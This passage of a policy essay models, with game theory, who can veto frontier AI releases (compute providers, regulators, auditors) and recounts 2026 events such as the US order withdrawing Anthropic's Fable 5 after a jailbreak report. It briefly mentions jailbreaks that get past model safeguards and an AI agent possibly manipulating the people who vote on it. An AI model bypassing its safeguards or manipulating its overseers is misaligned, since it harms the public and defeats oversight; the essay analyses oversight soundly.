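| Provider refuses, developer moves | 8 − *c* | −5 |
| Provider refuses, developer gives up | 0 | 0 |

We can solve the game by starting with the last decision, in which the developer moves if *c* is less than 8 and gives up if *c* is more. If moving costs 3, the provider can see that refusing would lose it the customer without preventing the release, so it serves the model even though it would prefer that nobody did. If moving costs 10, the provider refuses and the model stays unreleased. The provider's threat to refuse works only if the developer would lose more by switching than it would gain from the release.

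A developer that moves to another provider after a refusal may lose mostly time. Suppose the model is worth 8 if deployed now, the move costs 2, and the model's value falls by 1 for each month of delay because rivals catch up. The developer will then move if it can do so in less than six months. A refusal would therefore stop a developer that had to wait a year for new machines, but not one with spare capacity elsewhere.

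If a provider can cut off only a developer's whole account, refusing to serve a dangerous model does more harm to both of them. Suppose the account is worth 10 to the provider and serving the model reduces that by 5. Serving then leaves the provider with 5, while refusing leaves it with 0 at best, so it will serve the model even if a refusal would certainly stop the release.

A developer can also prepare for a refusal. Suppose it pays 1 in advance for a contract with a second provider, which lowers its switching cost from 10 to 3. The first provider will now serve the model, and the developer ends up with 7 instead of 0 without having to use the second contract. Developers already have commercial reasons to want several suppliers, such as lower prices and protection from breakdowns, so they may weaken a provider's veto without intending to.

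If each of several suppliers could run the model alone, the developer needs only one to agree. Adding suppliers therefore makes deployment easier, whereas adding veto holders makes it harder. For example, if each supplier would refuse a dangerous model 80% of the time, and they decide independently, all three suppliers would refuse only 51% of the time.

### Which developers depend on a separate provider

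Google, Meta and xAI do not depend on a separate provider in the way the game assumes. Heim and colleagues give Google as an example of a developer that builds data centres for its own products, and Meta as one that mainly uses its computing power itself. xAI built its Colossus data centre in Memphis to train its own models. When one company is both developer and provider, its management would have to deny computing power to its own project. Heim and colleagues want rules for compute providers to cover such companies too, so that a developer cannot avoid them by claiming to have no customers. Those rules would give regulators better records, but would not give another party the power to refuse.

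OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power. In 2024 OpenAI's main provider was Microsoft, while Anthropic worked with Amazon and Google. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had also signed large contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon, and Anthropic had signed one with Microsoft. With this many suppliers, a refusal by one would probably delay or shrink a release without preventing it. A refusal during training could do more damage, because the developer may have to adapt its software to different chips and the other suppliers may have no spare capacity.

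The switching costs are hard to estimate more exactly because they depend on how much notice a supplier must give, when it may suspend a customer and how much spare capacity its competitors have, and the companies keep most of this confidential.

### The Deployment Safety Board

A contract can give a provider evidence about a model's dangers that it cannot get from its machines, and a chance to object before release. Microsoft and OpenAI made such an arrangement through their joint Deployment Safety Board. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) wrote that the companies had established the board's processes in 2021. They also agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in a product. For each review, staff documented how the companies had measured and managed the risks, including the results of adversarial testing,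 in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The board reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. Microsoft then carried out a separate safety review of its own products.

It is less clear whether the board could veto anything. Microsoft's description of the process covers what the board examined and when, but not what would happen if the two companies disagreed. If a release needed both companies' consent, each had a veto. If OpenAI could go ahead after hearing Microsoft's objections, Microsoft only had a right to be notified, though it was unusually well informed.

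Microsoft and OpenAI have each been accused of avoiding review. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft disputed this at the time. In the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one, according to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site. This is weak evidence about the board, because the lawyer was asking an expert witness to assume the claim was true, and it is unclear from the article which review he meant. If either allegation is true, the safeguard worked only if the company that wanted to release the model submitted it for review.

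Sharing a model can also undo a joint veto. *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, a forum post, suggests that Microsoft's decisions could determine whether an unsafe model is released, however careful OpenAI is, if OpenAI has to share its models. Either company could then release the model, so the more optimistic one would decide, as in the unilateralist's curse. According to the post, Microsoft probably did not have immediate access to everything, since its Bing chatbot did not use the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had already refined with human feedback.

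Microsoft said in 2023 that it expected the board's process to evolve, and it is uncertain whether the board still exists. In October 2026 the company's president, Brad Smith, called for other safeguards: more testing before release, compulsory incident reporting and "safety brakes" that would let users stop an AI agent. NDTV's *Act With Urgency*, which reported the proposals, mentions no plan for cloud companies to refuse computing power to a developer.

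### Licences for computing power

The law could require providers to refuse service. Under the 2023 executive order, the government could make providers restrict foreign customers who had repeatedly used their services for cyberattacks. But Heim and colleagues found no explicit power to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that might become dangerous, and the existing powers did not cover American developers. They suggest that providers should withhold computing power for training runs above a certain size until the developer proves it has notified the government or received approval. Providers could ask for similar proof before serving a finished model.

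Such a law would make it harder to switch providers, because every provider in the country would have to refuse the same developer. The developer could still look for a provider abroad, so Heim and colleagues discuss an international "club" in which the United States and its allies would sell advanced chips only to countries that enforced the rules. They acknowledge that this could hurt American chip makers and would work only while the club's members led the world in making chips.

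Engineers could also design chips that run only with a licence. Under offline licensing, which Chandra and colleagues describe, the licence is a digitally signed permission that states how much computation the chip may do and when the permission expires. The chip checks the signature itself, without contacting anyone. Such chips would restrict even Google, Meta and xAI, which no outside cloud company can shut down. Refusal would also be easier, because the licence issuer could let a licence expire, whereas a cloud company now has to shut off a paying customer. Older chips without the mechanism would still work, so licensing would become effective only as developers replaced them.

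Chandra and colleagues use such a licence in a scheme for governing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. People affected by an agent decide for one period at a time whether it may run. They receive a special currency, which supporters pay into an "authorisation market" and opponents into a "halt market". If *m* people on one side contribute *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, that side's score is

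*S* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*cₘ*)².

The square roots give more weight to the number of contributors than to the size of their contributions. Five supporters who pay 4 each score 100, while one opponent who pays 36 scores 36. The supporters win, although they paid only 20 in total.

The agent may run if the supporters' score reaches a minimum and exceeds the opponents' score by a set margin, which can be larger for starting an agent than for keeping it running. Someone must also have certified that the agent is within safe limits. The licence then releases computing power according to the formula

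computing power = min(*Γ*, *ρ*),

where *ρ* grows with the supporters' lead and *Γ* is a ceiling based on safety evaluations. Extra support can buy the agent more computing power up to the ceiling, but it cannot raise the ceiling.

The vote can therefore stop an agent that the certifiers consider safe, but it cannot start one that they consider unsafe. The certifiers' veto is the one that matters for a dangerous model, and the scheme takes their judgement as given. Chandra and colleagues say that a market is inappropriate for catastrophic or irreversible harm. They designed the scheme for agents already in use, so it does not cover training.

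The scheme has other weaknesses. Chandra and colleagues do not assume that commercial companies would adopt it voluntarily, and suggest that a regulator could require it for some agents. They say the main unsolved problem is that an agent might manipulate the people who vote on it. They also rely on a separate system to prevent anyone from voting twice. Without one, the opponent in the example could split the same 36 among nine false identities, raising the opposing score from 36 to 324 and stopping the agent.

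### Power over competitors

If cloud companies can refuse to run models they haven't approved, they gain power over developers that may be their competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing power to other developers and also make AI models. Google, for example, supplies Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Google's Gemini. If Google refused to run a new Claude model, it might gain customers whether or not its safety concerns were sincere.

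Heim and colleagues expect their rules to have a limited effect on competition because the rules would apply only to customers whose workloads cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. That protects small companies, but the rules would still cover the frontier developers that compete most directly with the cloud companies. Heim and colleagues' other suggestions address this problem better. They would require providers to be independent enough from the developers they check, and they point out that many industries restrict how a platform's owner may compete with the businesses that use it.

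A government that can inspect a provider's records might also misuse them to spy on foreign developers, and Heim and colleagues think the United States and China would both have strong reasons to do so. They note that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. Foreign customers who feared this might move to providers in other countries, and the government would then see less than before.

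Heim and colleagues want formal rules on when a developer may use computing power at a given scale, with a process for appeals. If a provider could cut off a customer only when those rules required it, it would have less opportunity to abuse that power to harm a rival. But the provider would no longer be an independent check. Although it would make a government's decisions harder to evade, it could not stop a dangerous model that the government had wrongly approved.

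## What governments can stop

A government can penalize a release wherever the developer runs the model, while a cloud company can withhold only its own machines. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022) treats the regulator and the developer as players in a Stackelberg game, in which a leader chooses first and a follower sees that choice and responds in its own interest. A leader who can predict the response takes it into account when choosing.

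If the regulator moves first, it announces a rule and a penalty, and the developer then decides whether to release its model. The developer can also move first. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that the first mover does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the same game with simultaneous choices, provided that the second mover breaks ties in the first mover's favor. They suggest using one arrangement for civil AI and the other for safety-critical and military systems.

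### When a penalty deters

Suppose a developer gains *G* from a forbidden release, and the regulator detects the release with probability *q* and imposes a penalty *F*. The release is worth *G* − *qF* to the developer on average, so the penalty deters it only if *qF* is greater than *G*. In the release game, releasing a dangerous model was worth 8. If the regulator detects half of such releases, the penalty must be above 16 to deter them. A penalty of 10 would work only if the regulator detected more than 80% of them.

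Some existing penalties are far too small to pass this test. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its frontier AI law, which covers disclosure and reporting. A ban on dangerous releases with the same maximum fine would deter only releases worth less than $1 million to the developer, even if regulators detected every violation. Training a frontier model costs much more than that. Under the European Union's AI Act, a fine can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could owe €1.2 billion. If regulators detect half of all breaches, the expected fine would be €600 million.

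An order to withdraw the model also reduces what the developer gains. Suppose a dangerous model would earn 1 a month for eight months, and withdrawing it would cost the developer 2 in refunds and lost customers. If the order comes after one month, the developer loses 1 overall and would have done better not to release. If it comes after four months, the developer still gains 2.

These calculations assume that the regulator would carry out its threat, even though doing so causes losses. Customers lose a product, the developer may sue, and officials may lose a tool they use. Suppose those losses come to 4. If withdrawing a dangerous model promptly would prevent harm worth 12, the regulator will act. But if most of the harm has already happened, or strangers have copied the weights, withdrawal might prevent harm worth only 1. The regulator would then do better not to withdraw the model, and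 a developer that foresees this can ignore the threat.

If *r* is the chance that the regulator would punish a release it detects, the condition for deterrence becomes *qrF* > *G*. With a penalty of 20 and an 80% chance of detection, a developer that is sure the regulator would punish it expects to lose 16 and holds back. If it thinks the regulator is only 40% likely to do so, it expects to lose 6.4 and releases the model.

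A legislature can make the threat more believable by legally requiring officials to carry it out. A regulator can also punish one developer, even at a net loss, to deter the others. In the example where withdrawal causes a loss of 4 and prevents harm of 1, the net loss is 3. A later dangerous release would cause the public harm of 20, so the punishment is worthwhile if it makes such a release at least 15 percentage points less likely.

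### Formal powers in December 2026

The United States has no law requiring federal approval before a developer releases a model. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June only invites developers to share models early. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber capabilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that the final order cut the time allowed for the review to 30 days, from 90 in an earlier version.

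Developers that take part give the government a right to be notified. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. The order's ban on mandatory licensing applies only to the section on frontier models, and another clause preserves the powers that departments already have under other laws. The order therefore did not prevent the Commerce Department from using export controls against a developer ten days later.

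Export controls let the department require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad. Under the "deemed export" standard, giving a foreign national access inside the United States also counts as exporting. The department could therefore block foreign access to a model before launch by refusing a licence, or withdraw access afterwards by requiring one, though in principle Americans could go on using the model. The export rules generally exempt software that anyone can already obtain freely, so officials probably could not use them to recall published weights.

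The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, test a model and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Developers of the most capable models must also notify the Commission about them and report serious incidents. Developers do not, however, need the Commission's permission to launch a model. The Commission can remove a model only from the European market, and a developer that expects enforcement there can launch elsewhere first.

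American states rely on reporting. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary of the new rules, lists California's law, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut has focused on whistleblowers and reporting inside companies. California's law also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

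China's government comes closest to having a standing veto over release. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most public chatbots, and a company that fails to register cannot lawfully offer one. The measures do not apply to models that a company never offers to the public in mainland China.

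The Chinese assessment mostly concerns what a chatbot says. A 2024 technical standard requires developers to prepare a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering risks such as subversion, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. A model could meet these requirements and still be very good at breaking into computer networks, so China has a strong veto but bases it on a test for other dangers.

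| Government power | Type | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Notification, if the developer volunteers | Developers can decline |
| US export controls | Veto or withdrawal | Cover only access by foreign nationals |
| European Commission | Withdrawal and a duty to report | Covers only the European market |
| US state laws | Duty to report | No power to stop a release |
| China's security assessment | Veto | Covers only services offered to the public in mainland China |

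### The refusal to widen access to Mythos

The first American intervention of 2026 used none of these powers. When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April, it initially let 12 partners, including Amazon and Microsoft, use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software through a programme called Project Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then added about 40 American software companies in consultation with security agencies.

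Anthropic wanted to expand the programme again, but the White House refused, and Anthropic complied. The blogger thezvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, doubted that the White House had any legal right to refuse. By 5 May, Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) that the White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful models, 15 months after Trump had promised to free AI from government constraints.

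This was a veto in practice, but it covered only new customers, and nobody found out what would have happened if Anthropic had gone ahead. It may also have been a wrongful block. The European Union was pressing Anthropic to let important European companies use the model to protect themselves, and keeping a hacking tool from attackers also keeps it from defenders like these. Thezvi wondered whether officials had refused for security reasons or out of annoyance with Europe.

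The government later relented and approved a list of 111 organisations that Anthropic had submitted, many of them overseas. But Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. On 2 June Fortune (2026) put the total expansion at 150. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

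The expansion damaged trust. According to the Washington Post, the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic's next launch. An informal veto of this kind depends on the developer asking first, and officials seem to have concluded that Anthropic would no longer ask.

### Fable 5's launch and withdrawal

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model for general use, with safeguards to prevent cyberattacks. A source close to the company told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*) that Anthropic had notified officials of the launch several times and that they had not objected. Anthropic also said that the US government and Britain's AI institute had tested the model, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. None of its testers had found a universal jailbreak, a single trick that gets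 past the safeguards in general.

Researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a narrower jailbreak that they said could yield information useful in a cyberattack. Amazon told Anthropic about it. Herrera and Nolan report that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about another subject. The officials encouraged him to speak to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models.

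Anthropic's source said the government called at 1 p.m. the next day and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing an unspecified national security threat. An administration official gave Axios a different account, saying officials had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. Shortly after 5 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get approval before letting any foreign national, in any country, use either model. The company could face civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed.

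Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had to cut off everyone, and both models were offline by about 10 p.m. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, which made it one of the few government measures to restrict a frontier model's use inside the company that built it. But it restricted employees based on their nationality, which has little to do with how dangerous the model was.

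Lutnick's letter satisfied the conditions for deterrence. Anthropic could not hide a public product, the penalties were severe, and after that afternoon's calls the company had little reason to think the government was bluffing. It obeyed within about five hours. But the government was not a Stackelberg leader, because it announced no rule before the launch and responded only after Anthropic had acted.

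The government therefore stopped the model only after it had been on the market for three days. Anyone who had used it to find a flaw in a bank's software still knew about the flaw. Anthropic kept customer data for 30 days, which might help investigators trace misuse, but neither the company nor the government could undo that misuse. A formal veto might not have prevented this. The officials who tested Fable 5 before launch evidently found no reason to object, and Amazon reported the jailbreak only after the model was public.

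It is less clear how much depended on luck. In Herrera and Nolan's account, the intervention began with a scheduled call about another subject. But Axios reported that at least five other companies contacted senior officials on the Thursday evening and Friday morning, and the NSA wanted controls anyway. Without Jassy's call, the government might have acted later or in another way. In both accounts, officials were responding to warnings from companies, but neither account describes a procedure for getting such warnings to them.

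Amazon also supplied Anthropic with computing power, but neither account mentions a threat to cut it off. A provider that doubts its threat to refuse service would work can report its concerns to a government that can stop the release on every provider's machines.

### The dispute over Fable 5

Officials argued that Mythos had reached a new level of dangerous cyber capability. One told Axios that any model at that level would have to go through the administration, so that national security agencies could prepare their own defences first. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said there would have been no order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that the issue was serious but "should be easily resolved".

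Anthropic replied that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that if such a jailbreak were grounds for a recall, no frontier developer could release a new model. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments but wanted a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

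The two sides were partly answering different questions. Officials worried about what a model as capable as Mythos could do without its safeguards, while Anthropic defended the safeguards against one finding and said that other available models could produce the same results. Katie Moussouris, the head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and supported Anthropic on that point. She said the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking the kind of questions that defenders normally ask. Anthropic had shared the report with her, so her review is useful but not neutral.

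Her argument weakens the case for withdrawing the model that evening, but doesn't show that the model was safe. Herrera and Nolan write that many security experts consider every current model vulnerable to some jailbreak, with no known technical fix. If so, officials who demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass were asking for the impossible. But if every safeguard eventually fails, a regulator has good reason to judge a model by what it could do without safeguards.

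Officials had other grievances against Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation it had never applied to an American business. This does not prove that the June order was a punishment, but outsiders could not rule that out because the government published neither its evidence nor its criteria.

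The legal basis was uncertain too. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute LawAI, told Fortune that the letter relied on powers not designed for publicly accessible AI systems, especially those accessed through an API. Courts have also treated published computer code as protected speech. Bullock thought the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". But Anthropic had 90 minutes to respond to the first demand, and a court case takes months, so a power that a court might eventually reject can be as effective in a release decision as one that is legally secure.

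The withdrawal stopped customers' automated work in the middle of tasks. Some customers switched to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Scoop* of 27 June. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a limited number of trusted users, writing that the company had made significant progress on the risks and had promised to work with the government on standards and releases. Fable 5 had by then been offline for two weeks. Insiders expected it back within days, but the Pentagon and the NSA still had to approve its return, although its launch had required no approval.

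### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the first model that the American government asked a company to restrict before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science, asked OpenAI to release it first to a small set of government-approved partners. Altman discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June. A source said Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" it. The source also said the government had intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

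The limited release began on 26 June. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI submitted customers' names and the government gave feedback on them. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary but objected to making this kind of process the "long-term default". OpenAI assessed that Sol, the most capable version, had not reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one.

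The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* of 7 July reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the public release followed on 9 July. A White House official denied that the administration had given permission, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

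The official was right that the June order created no licence. But a company that lets officials comment on its customer list, against its own stated preference, probably believes their opinion carries weight. The Fable 5 order had come two weeks earlier, and one person familiar with it told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House" afterwards. In the deterrence condition, the Fable 5 order had raised *r*, the probability of punishment as a developer estimates it, so the government could expect developers to comply with a request.

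That precedent may be only part of the explanation. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. OpenAI had also planned two more weeks of human testing before general release, and the public launch came 13 days after the limited one. If OpenAI would have waited anyway, the government had little influence over the date and mainly affected which customers got access first.

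The GPT-5.6 case is still the best evidence that the US government can veto a model's release in practice, since the restriction came before most people could use the model. Nobody knows what the government would have done if OpenAI had refused. OpenAI complied partly because it expected a wide release within weeks, and a company told to wait a year would have had more reason to challenge the government's legal powers in court.

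The arrangement soon spread. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 18 July 2026) described a CNBC report that the administration was choosing which companies could use new models. According to CNBC's two sources, Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the partner lists of their similar programmes, Glasswing and Daybreak. The White House again called participation voluntary.

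### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The June order gave agencies 60 days to replace this case-by-case bargaining with a framework. They finished on 1 August and, CBS News reported, did not publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says the White House showed it to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the political left and right signed a letter asking for it to be published.

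*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported in August that the framework exempts open-weight models made by American companies. If so, the review doesn't cover the form of deployment that nobody can undo. The framework was still secret on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

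Keeping rules secret undermines a government's advantage in moving first, because developers cannot adjust their behaviour to rules they cannot read. Suppose safeguards cost a developer 1 and a release is worth 8. If the developer knows that the safeguards would cut the chance of a block from 30% to 5%, they are worth 2 to it (25% of 8), so it pays for them. If it thinks officials will block 30% of releases whatever it does, it doesn't. An unpredictable veto can stop some dangerous models, but it gives developers little reason to make their models safer.

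The government has a reason to keep its tests for cyber capability classified, since publishing them could help a developer train a model to pass or show attackers which abilities officials consider most valuable. That reason doesn't justify withholding the list of covered developers, the deadlines or any right of appeal. The government could make these public and still keep the tests secret, just as food inspectors can arrive unannounced under published hygiene rules.

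Critics see the system as licensing without the protections a licensing law would contain. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, told Fortune that it had "no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power". A secret standard makes it easier for officials to favour one company over another, and harder for companies to prove favouritism. Thezvi accepts that some government review of the most capable models is necessary, and blames the improvised system on years of refusing to prepare a better one.

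### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", often called the White House accord. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four "layers". Each company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator must each check that this monitoring works. An independent board committee must receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

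The accord gives nobody outside the company a veto. Under its text, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", so the developer keeps control and the outsiders check how well that control works. The auditor may discover that a control has failed, but the published commitments don't let it delay a release. The board committee is the only one of the four that might be able to delay one, and it belongs to the company. Signing the accord also did not commit Nvidia to withholding chips from a developer that breaks it.

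Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing it. With no penalty for breaking the accord, *F* is zero, and even perfect detection would deter companies only through embarrassment or lost customers. A company that falsely claimed in public to comply might still face a lawsuit for deceiving its customers or investors.

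The companies agreed to more definite dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, each will form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same date, they will announce a process for internal controls that keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" for their board committees to have reviewed compliance by then.

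On this timetable, the auditors start as much as a month before the standards are due. They can use the time to learn how a company works, but they can't check its compliance with standards it hasn't written. Because the companies write the standards, an auditor could honestly report that a company met all of them while a dangerous model went on sale. Who chooses and pays the auditor also matters.

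### A proposed veto with a deadline

Congress is considering a bill that would give the government a veto over AI model releases. Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act in the House of Representatives on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The agency would test whether the model poses serious cyber threats or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

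The NSA would have 30 days to review the model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer could generally deploy it only after carrying out the agency's recommendations. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway. This rule protects developers from indefinite delays, but it would also make the strength of the veto depend on the agency's budget. Suppose reviewers wrongly approve 20% of the dangerous models they review, like the checkers in the earlier example. If they also finish only three-quarters of their reviews in time, 40% of dangerous models would get through.

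Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations cannot replace the government because they lack its capacity and security clearances. The bill would require officials to raise objections before a launch, rather than after it as in the Fable 5 case, and a developer that had carried out their recommendations would know its standing with the government. The bill would not help with jailbreaks discovered after launch, so the government would still need a lawful way to withdraw a model.

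The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats won both houses in the November elections and seem eager to investigate technology companies, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found no settled plan for AI legislation. Duball reported in September that Trump still opposed a federal law. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds majority in each house. By Lau and colleagues' seat totals, even a united Democratic Party would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

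## When those who must approve gain from release

Most of the checkers in the earlier examples wanted what was best for the public and failed only when they misjudged a model. Real veto holders also have their own interests. A cloud company that owns part of a developer makes money when the developer's model succeeds, while most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. The company may therefore approve a model that it has correctly judged to be dangerous.

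### Private gains and public losses

Suppose that releasing a model brings a total benefit of *B* but has a probability *p* of causing harm *H*. Party *i* receives a share *sᵢ* of the benefit and bears a share *dᵢ* of the harm. If it considers only its own gains and losses, it approves the release when

*sᵢB* > *p dᵢH*.

Suppose *B* is $10 billion, *H* is $500 billion and *p* is 5%. The expected harm to society is $25 billion, which is $15 billion more than the benefit, so society should refuse. The table uses invented shares to show what each party would do.

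| Party | Share of benefit | Share of harm | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Decision | Highest *p* it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.6 | 0.02 | $6bn | $0.5bn | Approves | 60% |
| Compute provider with a stake in the developer | 0.2 | 0.02 | $2bn | $0.5bn | Approves | 20% |
| Regulator that bears the whole harm | 0.05 | 1 | $0.5bn | $25bn | Refuses | 0.1% |
| Society | 1 | 1 | $10bn | $25bn | Should refuse | 2% |

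The shares of harm add up to more than 1 because the regulator counts other people's losses as its own, either from a sense of duty or because voters will blame it.

The last column is *sᵢB*/(*dᵢH*), the probability of disaster at which a party would be indifferent about release. The developer would accept thirty times as much risk as society should. The regulator would accept too little. Because it bears all the blame for a disaster and receives little of the benefit, it would block a model with a 1% chance of disaster, even though society would gain from the release. A party accepts the right amount of risk only if its share of the harm equals its share of the benefit.

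Liability can bring the two shares closer together. The developer would refuse to release this model only if it expected to pay at least 24% of the damage, or $120 billion after a disaster. A company worth less than that would go bankrupt before paying in full, so liability beyond its worth would not affect its decision. The provider gains less from the release and would refuse if it expected to pay 8%, or $40 billion. If the developer cannot easily find another provider, making the provider liable could stop the release with a third of the liability.

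### When another veto adds nothing

The political scientist George Tsebelis studied "veto players", the people or bodies that must agree before a government can change a policy. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), he showed that a new veto player adds no constraint if its preferences lie among those of the existing ones. He calls such a player "absorbed".

If three parties hold positions along a line from left to right, and each prefers policies closer to its own position, then the middle party must prefer any proposal that both end parties prefer to the current policy. Giving the middle party a veto therefore blocks no proposal that the other two would both approve.

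Tsebelis proves the rule for any number of policy dimensions by contradiction. He supposes that every existing veto player prefers the proposal and the new one prefers the current policy. A boundary halfway between the two policies separates players closer to the proposal from those closer to the current policy. The existing players are therefore all on one side and the new player is on the other, so the new player cannot be located among them.

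His example is the French president, who can refuse to sign government decrees. This power makes no difference when the president belongs to the parliamentary majority. But when François Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its decrees. The majority bypassed him by introducing the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

A decision about release has only two outcomes, so whoever accepts the least risk decides. Suppose a second cloud company would receive 10% of the benefit and bear 0.5% of the harm. It would accept up to a 40% chance of disaster, while the first provider accepts only up to 20%, so it would approve every model that the first approves. Giving the second company a veto would make the process look safer, because the developer could cite three approvals instead of two, but the same models would be released.

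Tsebelis's rule is about preferences and assumes that everyone is judging the same facts. If the second cloud company ran its own test and put the chance of disaster at 50%, it would refuse a model that the first company had approved and still put at 5%. The second company's veto could then be useful despite its weak incentives to refuse, but only against a model it thought extremely dangerous.

### Buying a regulator's consent

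In the example, the regulator that bears the whole harm stops the release because it expects to lose $24.5 billion. The developer and the provider together expect to gain $7 billion after subtracting their own share of the harm, so they cannot afford to compensate the regulator.

Now suppose the regulator bears only 5% of the harm, perhaps because most of the victims would live abroad or because its officials would have left office by then. Approving the model brings it $0.5 billion and costs it $1.25 billion, so it loses $0.75 billion and still refuses. Left to itself, this regulator is a better judge than the stricter one, because its equal shares of benefit and harm lead it to accept the same 2% risk that society should. But the other two parties gain more than nine times what it loses, so they could buy its consent with a favour worth $1 billion. All three would then gain, and everybody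 else would lose about $21 billion.

This is collusion, an open or tacit agreement in which a checker overlooks a fault in return for some benefit. The economist Jean Tirole analysed it with a model of three parties, in which a principal hires a supervisor to get information about an agent's work. For AI, the public is the principal, the regulator is the supervisor and the developer is the agent.

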